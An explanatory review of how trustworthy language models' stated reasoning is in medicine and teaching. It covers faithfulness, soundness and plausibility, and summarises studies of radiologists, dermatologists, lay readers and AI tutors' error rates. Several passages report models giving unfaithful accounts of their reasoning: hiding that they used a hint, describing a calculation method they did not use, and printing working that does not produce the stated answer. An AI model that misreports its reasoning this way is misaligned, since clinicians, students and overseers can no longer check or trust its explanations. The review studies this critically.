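# The Trustworthiness of Language Model Reasoning in Education and Healthcare, and How It Could Be Assured

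## What is a model's reasoning, and what do clinics and classrooms use it for?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Doctors ask them about treatments, patients about symptoms and students about coursework, and teachers use them to draft comments on students' work. The reply usually contains an answer and some reasons for it, and readers often use the reasons to decide whether to believe the answer. Whether the reasons are trustworthy is a separate question from whether the answer is right.

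Nobody programs the reasons in. Developers train a model on large amounts of text, and in training it acquires its own ways of solving problems. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an introduction to research by the company that makes Claude, describes these strategies as encoded in billions of computations for every word, which the developers themselves mostly cannot interpret. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the process as a formula:

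T, A = M(x, C)

Here x is the user's prompt, C is any context supplied with it, such as a patient's record, and M is the model. M generates the intermediate reasoning, T, and the answer, A, both as text. T may describe the computation that led to A, but it is not a log of that computation.

### Three texts that users may take for the reasoning

Stated reasoning means any reasons a model writes for the user to read, before or after the answer. The term covers quite different texts.

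A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes on the way to its answer. Users of earlier models could get one by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a juggler has 16 balls, of which half are golf balls, and one in every two golf balls is blue. To find the number of blue golf balls, the model writes that 16 / 2 = 8 and 8 / 2 = 4, and answers 4. Newer models, which developers call reasoning models, write such steps without being asked. The steps often improve the answer because they split a hard problem into easier ones.

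Many users see only a summary of a model's chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for software developers, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and on the newest models even the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also shows the reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models only in summarized form, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can return the full text from the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. So a doctor who opens a panel labelled "thinking" may well be reading a summary that a different model wrote.

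A post-hoc explanation gives reasons written after the answer is fixed. Anthropic's researchers asked an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method is valid, but the researchers had traced the computation inside the model and found that it used a different one, in which one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people write, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

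Reasoning that appears before a model's answer can still be a post-hoc explanation. Wang and colleagues cite work by Lanham and colleagues in which a model sometimes reached its answer first and then wrote the "steps" leading up to it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, points out that asking a model to explain a decision may also influence the decision.

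### Five properties, on one triangle

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong in a chain of thought, using the problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In the correct working, the third side is √(25 + 144) = √169 = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

Reasoning is sound if its facts are true and its steps follow logically, whatever process produced it. The working above is sound. An unsound version gives the third side as 16 but then adds it as 13 to reach 30. Barez and colleagues use this example to illustrate errors that other researchers have documented in real models, where a mistake goes uncorrected in the text but the final answer is still right.

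Reasoning-answer consistency is a weaker requirement. The stated reasoning only has to support the answer. If a model takes the third side to be 16 and answers 33, its answer is wrong but consistent with its reasoning, since 5 + 12 + 16 is 33. A model is inconsistent if its reasoning reaches 30 but it gives 32 as its final answer. Anyone can detect that inconsistency from the text alone.

Stated reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine adding a false hint to the prompt, that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. If the model copies 32 into its last step and gives it as the answer without mentioning the hint, the output is unfaithful. If the model instead states that it took the sum from the prompt, the output is faithful, though the answer is still wrong.

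Suppose the hint had been correct. A model that copied the 30 and a model that calculated it could print the same working, but only the second model's working would be faithful. To tell them apart, someone has to run a perturbation test, which means changing something and seeing how the model responds. One could delete the hint, or change the 13 in the working to 14 and see whether the answer changes to 31.

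Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into parts: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps rather than on some unstated cause, and the account must disclose every critical factor, though it need not list every internal operation. They add soundness as a fourth part, though they concede that a model can itself reason incorrectly. It seems cleaner to leave soundness out, since a model that miscalculates and accurately reports the miscalculation is faithful but unsound. Researchers have also not settled on one measure of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on faithfulness in reasoning models, cites a finding that different measures give divergent results on the same data, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which test produced it.

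Plausibility is how convincing the reasoning seems to a reader. Numbered steps that name Pythagoras' theorem can convince a hurried reader even when they end in the wrong answer, 32. "The perimeter is 30 because triangles like this usually come to about 30" has the right number but would persuade hardly anyone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness because a fluent, persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that influenced the output. Wang and colleagues warn that reasoning models' false statements come in more structured and coherent prose and are harder to notice.

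Robustness means that irrelevant changes to a question don't make the answer or the reasoning wrong. A robust model still finds 13 and then 30 if the legs are given in the other order or the triangle is described as blue. A model that isn't robust might leave out the third side when the triangle is blue, and answer 17. The reasoning can also become wrong while the answer stays at 30. MATCHA, a framework for testing how well reasoning and answers match, checks for this kind of failure.

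### What an accuracy score misses

Answers can be right or wrong and reasoning can be sound or unsound, which gives four combinations. The triangle supplies an example of each.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Third side 13, answer 30 | Third side 16, answer 30 |
| Wrong answer | Working reaches 30, final answer 32 | Third side 16, answer 33 |

An accuracy score is the share of answers that match the key. It does not distinguish a slip in the last line from a mistake in the method, and it gives full credit to right answers reached by unsound reasoning. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, 18 of them by unsound reasoning. Its accuracy is 90%, but it answered only 72% of the questions correctly with sound reasoning, a figure that cannot be calculated from the accuracy score alone.

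Researchers who do examine the reasoning sort these cases in different ways, and their use of the word "faithful" can mislead. Wang and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues sorted outputs by hand into "faithful" (answer and process both correct), "unfaithful" (correct answer, incorrect process) and "false" (incorrect answer). Li and colleagues called an output faithful when the reasoning and the answer were both correct or both incorrect. Neither scheme shows what produced the answer, so a model that copied its 30 from a hint and wrote correct working around it would count as faithful under both.

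### Where people use these models

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists these medical uses: summaries of patient records, automated clinical notes, dialogue with patients and early-stage support for clinical decisions. The model's reasons matter most in decision support, where a clinician describes a case and the model proposes diagnoses, tests or treatments. Ren and colleagues also built a test from real hospital data and found that models did much worse on it than on exam-style questions, which is one reason to be careful with high exam scores.

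Clinicians have adopted these tools quickly. OpenEvidence, an AI reference platform for clinicians, had 703,265 monthly users in the United States in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and about 14% concerned diagnosis. Study author Anupam Jena noted that physicians often use the tool in areas where they lack specific expertise. In those areas, they are least able to judge an answer on sight and most need good reasons for it.

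In a poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026), 29% of US adults reported turning to AI chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Yam (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that some users want help with a diagnosis of their own, others want to understand their lab results, and nearly all find the information helpful. Physicians are warier, and nearly half said in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) that they would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results.

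In education, models are mainly used for tutoring and for feedback or marking. In tutoring, the model explains a concept or works through a problem with a student. For feedback or marking, a teacher supplies the student's work and a marking scheme, and the model drafts comments or a grade. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) cites a study of 438 medical students in Austria, 80% of whom had used AI for their studies or assignments, most commonly to have concepts explained and questions answered. The figure is therefore a poor guide to use in schools, and it doesn't cover marking.

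### What each reader needs the reasons for

A clinician uses a model's reasons first of all to check its advice, for example whether the chart shows the raised potassium that the model cites, or whether the guideline recommends that drug at this stage. These checks concern the soundness of the reasoning, and a competent reader with time can do many of them. The clinician may also have to justify the decision later to the patient, a colleague or an inquiry, so the reasons must support the action taken. Faithfulness becomes important when the model relied on something that it left out. Barez and colleagues describe a medical recommendation that rests on a spurious correlation (a pattern in the data with no medical meaning) that the stated reasoning omits. A clinician could check every stated step and find each one acceptable without seeing the factor they should have objected to.

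Patients mostly want to know what to do, such as whether to go to the emergency department tonight, stop taking a tablet or wait until Monday. Few can check the medical claims, but they can judge whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to them and seems to fit their symptoms. Bad advice can also come with a plausible explanation.

A student often needs the reasoning more than the answer. The answer to the triangle problem matters in homework only because it shows that the method worked, and a student who copies down a third side of 16 has learned something false even though the final answer is right. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez make the same point about medical training, where students have to understand how a diagnosis is constructed as well as reach the correct one. They recommend that students work through a case and justify their own conclusions before consulting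 an AI tool. Wang and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues, who consider faithfulness critical in healthcare and plausibility essential in education. Plausibility does matter in education, since a student learns nothing from an explanation they cannot follow. But soundness should come first in a tutor's reasoning, because an unsound explanation that is easy to follow teaches the wrong method.

Teachers need reasons they can use to defend a mark to a student or parent. A model's comments have to support the mark, and they should also be the actual reasons for it. Suppose a model gives an essay 14 out of 20 because of its length, but comments that the evidence is thin. The teacher defends the mark with that comment. The student then adds evidence, resubmits at the same length and gets 14 again, because the evidence did not affect the mark.

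### Assurance

Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It includes testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and the results can go into an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Much of this work can be done without examining the system's reasoning, by measuring how often its answers are right and tracking what happens to the people who follow them.

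Reasoning-based assurance examines a model's reasoning as well as its answers. It is not a recognised standard, so a hospital or school cannot ask a vendor for a certificate. Barez and colleagues propose something similar, arguing that responsible deployment in sensitive domains requires auditing the reasoning used to reach an answer along with the output.

Reading a chain of thought and finding it sensible would not amount to such an audit, though researchers often treat the text as if it showed how the model works. Barez and colleagues found that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought based a central claim on the text as evidence of how the model works. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did. These counts are rough because the medical group is small and a language model, GPT-4o, sorted the papers from excerpts.

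## Does seeing the reasoning help doctors and patients judge an AI's advice?

A model's stated reasoning helps doctors and patients if it leads them to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, which is called appropriate reliance. If it only makes them accept more advice, whether right or wrong, it adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Experiments on doctors and lay people have found both effects.

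### Why people rely on reasons

Reasoning lets people check an answer without having to work it out from scratch. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to accept or reject a model's answers to yes/no questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Many participants said they read the reasoning to check the answer. It also affected their decisions, as they accepted 94% of answers that came with correct reasoning and 86% of those that came with flawed reasoning. But every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether people judge answers better with it than without it.

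Fluent text also sounds competent. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, some trainees named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, considers fluency a plausible cause of over-reliance but found no study that tested this directly. Sun and colleagues tested the related effect of tone by adding one confident or hesitant sentence to the model's reasoning. Participants accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence and 84% with the hesitant one, a bigger difference than flawed reasoning made.

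Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, cite earlier work showing that people verify an AI's answer only when the effort is low enough. Sánchez hypothesises that checking a diagnosis argued in prose may take much the same thinking as making one, whereas a doctor can check a flagged spot on a scan by looking at it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people used a chatbot with plausible misinformation planted in it. Those it misled least tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified the chatbot's response. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may differ from others in many ways.

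Doctors also have to justify their decisions. Most of the German trainees said that the physician remained responsible, whatever the model advised. Sánchez endorses a recommendation that clinicians should be able to give reasons for accepting or rejecting a system's advice, beyond the fact that the system gave it, and should record those reasons. The recommendation comes from an opinion article on professional ethics, not from an experiment on how doctors behave. A doctor could also appear to follow it by copying the model's reasons into the record.

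Some of this reliance has little to do with AI. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Radiologists shown a chain of thought

Testing whether reasons improve decisions requires comparing people who see them with people who don't. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, which gave 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of picking one from a list.

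The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. The control group had no AI. The other three saw advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4. One group got a brief answer with little or no explanation, one got a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and one got a chain of thought leading to a single diagnosis. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes.

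The chain-of-thought group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, which worked without AI. It was also 7.2 points more accurate than the brief-answer group and 9.7 points more accurate than the list group. Neither the brief answers nor the lists produced a statistically significant gain over the control group.

Spitzer and colleagues also measured adherence, the share of assessments in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. For the lists, they counted only the model's first choice.

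| Advice format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists spot the model's errors, but their results suggest this only in comparison with the lists, not with the brief answers. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, the radiologists followed the diagnosis 80.0% of the time in the list format, 30.4% in the chain-of-thought format, and 30.6% in the brief-answer format, which gave them hardly any reasoning to inspect. The lists may have made errors harder to reject, perhaps because five named options discouraged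 radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

The correctness of the explanation had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice, and much less than the correctness of the diagnosis. In the chain-of-thought group, radiologists followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong. In the other two groups, a wrong explanation reduced adherence to correct diagnoses by 9 and 13 points. The radiologists may have mainly compared the diagnosis with the image and given the text less weight. If so, their own skill protected them from some bad advice, but they could miss a wrong explanation when the diagnosis looked right.

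Another possible cause of the 12.2-point gain is that the model gave better advice when it wrote a chain of thought. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases in that format and in 75% when it gave a brief answer. When it listed five diagnoses, the first was right in 65% of cases, and the list included the right one in 80%. The radiologists in the chain-of-thought group therefore had only four errors to catch in 20 cases, compared with five for brief answers and seven for the first choices on the lists.

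Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The chain-of-thought group still did better, with odds of a right answer about 1.7 times those of the brief-answer group. Second, they looked only at cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, the chain of thought had no significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with a list, 89.6% with a brief answer and 77.6% without AI.

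The researchers point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference. That is fair, but in those cases the groups also received advice of different quality. The experiment gives good evidence that prompting GPT-4 for a chain of thought led to better decisions, but much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning was the cause. The model alone outscored every group of radiologists, so on average they would have done better on these cases by copying it.

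### Dermatologists shown cited sources

A model can also support an answer with sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer and cites the passages it used. The 46 physicians in the study, all working in dermatology, saw no prose reasoning, so the study is evidence about reasons in a broad sense, not about chains of thought.

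Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Because average accuracy mixes these gains and losses, Chanda and colleagues used two measures developed by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they started out wrong and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they started out right and CORA was wrong. A physician would ideally score 100% on both. One who always copied CORA would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who never changed an answer would score the reverse.

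Relative AI reliance = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

So the physicians didn't defer blindly, but they missed about a third of the chances to correct themselves and gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. These rates differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
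|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one, compared with 2 of the 25 where no passage did.

Trusting the citations was still sensible overall. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the rest. In the left-hand column of the table, physicians gained 93 right answers by switching and lost 15. But a cited passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

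These figures don't prove that the citations caused the switching, because the study didn't randomise perceived support. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who already found a wrong answer tempting may have been more likely both to see support for it and to adopt it. The groups are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure is wide (17.2% to 52.6%), though it lies well below the interval for the 92.0% figure. Everyone saw citations, so the rise in accuracy could partly be due to CORA's answers alone or to a second look at the question.

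### Trained physicians given planted errors

Spitzer and Chanda's teams both relied on errors that their models happened to make. Planting the errors and deciding at random who sees them is a stricter way to measure the effect of wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in NEJM AI with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

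Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half were offered the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

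Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

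These averages include the three cases where both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted loss on the other three was about 23 points, twice the average loss of 11.6.

The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead physicians who have had training and are free to ignore it. It doesn't show that training is useless since, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group for comparison. Nor does it isolate the effect of reasons, because the researchers varied whether the advice was right and not whether it came with an explanation. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make such physicians more careful.)

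### Lay people shown a model's rationale

The best medical evidence on lay readers comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026), which reports experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The lay participants judged from images whether moles were cancerous (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*). A diagnostic AI advised them, and some also saw an explanation written by a language model.

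In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, when the AI was right, these written explanations improved lay people's accuracy more than any other kind of explanation, by about 13%, but they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* attributes the overall improvement largely to deference, and reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague explanation makes few claims that could be false, so readers have little to object to.

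The physicians in the same study had the harder task of proposing possible diagnoses for skin conditions. Wrong advice misled them much less. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone, but Digital Health Insights reports that the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

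Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested lay readers on questions outside medicine. They gave high school graduates very hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for judging well. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

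| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Post-hoc arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, chains of thought and post-hoc explanations raised acceptance whether or not the answer was correct. The figures support this only for the one-sided post-hoc argument, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. With a full chain of thought, participants accepted many more right answers but did not accept more wrong ones.

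Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 41.9% with the full chain of thought and 47.3% with no explanation, so the chain of thought did better by this measure too. It helped these readers somewhat, but mostly by persuading them to accept right answers. They still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

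Participants accepted 86.7% of the AI's answers when they found its chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were right less often in the first case (55.8%) than in the second (66.7%). The physicians in Chanda's study also accepted or resisted advice according to how good the support for it looked to them. That impression was not a dependable sign of a right answer in either study.

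People's preferences are not a good guide either. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people examples of reasoning in six formats, on problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding planted errors in a plain chain of thought. With the formats they preferred, they more often mistook correct reasoning for faulty reasoning, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check. The researchers had asked them to look for errors, which patients don't normally do when they read a chatbot's reply.

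Even careful readers cannot tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful. Palod and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw explanations one at a time rated responses equally trustworthy whether their explanations were unfaithful or genuine.

### Why these results can all be true

Average accuracy can rise while people become worse at resisting wrong advice. The result depends on how often each kind of disagreement comes up:

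Net gain = (user wrong, AI right) × share who switch − (user right, AI wrong) × share who give up their answer

In Chanda's study, physicians gained 110 correct answers from the 171 disagreements in which CORA was right and lost 17 from the 48 in which they were right. They lost another six on questions that CORA had answered correctly, which left a net gain of 87 in 736 decisions, or 11.8 percentage points. The gain was large mainly because CORA was usually right when it disagreed with the physicians.

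Suppose instead that there had been 100 disagreements of each kind, all with citations that seemed supportive, and that the physicians had behaved as before. They would have gained about 77 right answers and lost about 65, so the habits that clearly helped them with a mostly accurate system would have helped very little. Qazi's team planted errors in half of the cases and Palod's team made half of the answers wrong, so both experiments reveal over-reliance that average results from ordinary use could hide. For the same reason, they don't show how much harm over-reliance does when errors are rare.

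The experiments also made different comparisons. Spitzer's, Xu's and Palod's teams compared advice with and without an explanation. Chanda's team compared physicians before and after they saw advice, and Qazi's compared right advice with wrong advice. AI advice could help on average even if wrong advice does harm and the explanation adds little to either effect.

Readers also differ in what they can check the reasons against. A radiologist has the image and years of training, while a lay person looking at a mole has mostly the explanation. This probably explains much of the contrast in Xu's study, although the two groups did different tasks, which weakens the comparison. Expertise protects only partly against wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced radiologists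 rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%, and the most experienced rated 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%.

Doctors can also ignore good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access helped so little, but if doctors cannot tell when a model is right, they may gain little from a model more accurate than they are.

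Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases and online tasks, where a mistake harms nobody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses, which the specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading. To check whether the specialists had adopted the chatbot's assessments, the researchers compared their notes for these patients with their notes for patients who had not used it, and found no detectable difference. The trial did not test the effect of showing reasons, and the specialists could have accepted a few wrong diagnoses without changing the overall pattern of their notes.

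## How often are AI tutors' explanations wrong, and do students notice?

The radiologists who saw GPT-4's chain of thought could compare it with the scan in front of them. A student usually has nothing similar to compare a tutor's explanation with, because checking it requires the knowledge it should be teaching. The student can still look up a claim or redo the working, but deciding which claims to check takes some knowledge of the subject, and checking all of them takes up the time that a tutor saves.

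Columbia DBMI reports that in Xu's experiments with skin images, explanations of wrong diagnoses lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, and people with more clinical experience were better at resisting bad advice. Most students are similarly inexperienced in the subject they are studying. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) argues that in language learning, too, the people most exposed to faulty AI feedback are the least likely to have the expertise to recognize it.

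### Errors in feedback on a statistics exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) counts the errors in feedback that a 2023 version of GPT-4 gave 70 students on a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich. For each exercise, the exam platform gave GPT-4 the task, the student's answer, the scoring guidelines and the correct solution, so it did not have to solve the exercises itself. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a second checked the errors the first had flagged.

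They found at least one error in 167 pieces of feedback, or 7.0%. They counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student, including single wrong words, so not all of these errors were serious. But a student who did the whole exam received 38 pieces of feedback, of which more than two, on average, contained an error.

Students who had answered wrongly got most of the faulty feedback. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with 2.6% of the feedback on right answers, so the students who most needed an explanation were about four times as likely to get a flawed one.

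Herklotz and colleagues expect most students to notice the more obvious errors, although an unsure student might accept a wrong correction. For example, in 10 cases GPT-4 rejected an answer of 0.3021 euros because the model solution gave the amount as 30 cents. In 34 cases it incorrectly responded that students had used the wrong table, because it was using the table from an earlier exercise.

They worry more about fluent but wrong or misleading explanations of concepts. In 14 cases, GPT-4 gave one formula for chi-squared, a statistic used to test whether two categorical variables are related, but described the steps of a different method. In six cases, it implied that the Spearman correlation works only for continuous measurements, when it also works for ranked data. A student who needed the feedback would be unlikely to notice that error.

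### A wrong explanation with the right number

One exercise gave a formula for predicting how much a household spends on its summer holiday. The formula used the household's income and whether it had children, coded as 1 for any number of children and 0 for none. In 30 cases GPT-4 treated this variable as the number of children. One piece of feedback told the student to identify the independent variables, identify the dependent variable and insert the values. For an income of 2,700 euros and two children, it gave this calculation:

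259.02195 + 0.27891 × 2,700 − 66.71902 × 2 = 945.3599

GPT-4's final answer of 945.36 euros is the right prediction for a household with children, but the calculation as printed comes to 878.64 euros. The steps look like a textbook's, yet they subtract 66.72 twice instead of once. GPT-4 had the correct solution in its prompt and may well have copied the final figure from there.

A student could discover with a calculator that the two sides don't match. But one who only compared the result with the answer key would see that it was right, and might conclude that each extra child lowers predicted spending by about 67 euros, when the formula predicts the same spending for one child as for five.

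### Error rates for newer models

The Munich figures describe a model that is now several generations old. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 900 conversations held between February 2025 and July 2026 with 35 chatbots set up by college teachers. When the researchers exported the data, 30 of the chatbots ran on Claude models and five on GPT models. In the larger collection they came from, nearly all the Claude chatbots used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nearly all the GPT chatbots used GPT-5.4, though some earlier conversations probably involved older versions.

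The chatbots gave incorrect content in 10.1% of conversations. This rate isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's in Munich, because a conversation typically contained several replies and counted as incorrect if any of them contained an error. The chatbots also had no model solution for each question. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did most of the labelling. It agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 45 conversations, but agreement was measured across all 29 kinds of failure in the study together, so it may have been better or worse for factual errors.

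Liu and colleagues then added instructions to the ten busiest chatbots, including an instruction to base claims on evidence and check reasoning. They recruited 200 college students to act as the intended users. The share of conversations with incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%, which suggests that some of these errors can be avoided without changing the models. But the share in which the chatbot gave the answer away too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

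A tutor can also fail by approving work that is wrong. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children worked on tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of blocks, and shared their screens with Google's Gemini. The researchers classified 1,170 of Gemini's classroom responses. In 371 of them (31.7%), Gemini missed an error, for instance by telling a child that the blocks were nested correctly when they weren't. In another 48 (4.1%), it diagnosed an error that did not exist.

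The first figure understates the problem, since nearly half of the responses came when there was no error to find. Gemini missed the error in 67% of the 555 responses where there was one. A mistake that a child left in place may have been counted several times, so 67% is not the share of mistakes that went uncorrected. In a smaller pilot, Gemini missed the error in only 8 of 45 such responses, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the circumstances.

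### Feedback for language learners

Language teaching has fewer answers that are simply right or wrong, so *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests models against criteria that experienced teachers reviewed. It contains more than 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson or commenting on a learner's work. A response earns points for each desirable criterion it meets and loses points for undesirable content, and its score is the total as a share of the points available.

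Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of nine models, at 85.5%. On the hard tasks, the large models scored between 69.9% and 73.4%. A response can lose points for leaving out something useful as well as for errors, so these scores are not accuracy rates, and Claude's does not mean that 14.5% of its explanations were wrong.

Knight and Edgell (2026) report in *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?* that the models were better at planning lessons than at giving feedback. The models also did noticeably worse on tasks involving younger and lower-level learners, who are presumably the least able to catch a mistake.

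Knight and colleagues describe how the feedback goes wrong, though they don't say how often. Suppose a learner uses the wrong past form of a verb. They may not know the form, may have misunderstood the context, or may have overlooked subject-verb agreement. Each cause calls for different help. If the model confidently picks the wrong cause, its explanation will be wrong about this learner even if everything it writes about English grammar is true, and checking a grammar book would not expose the error.

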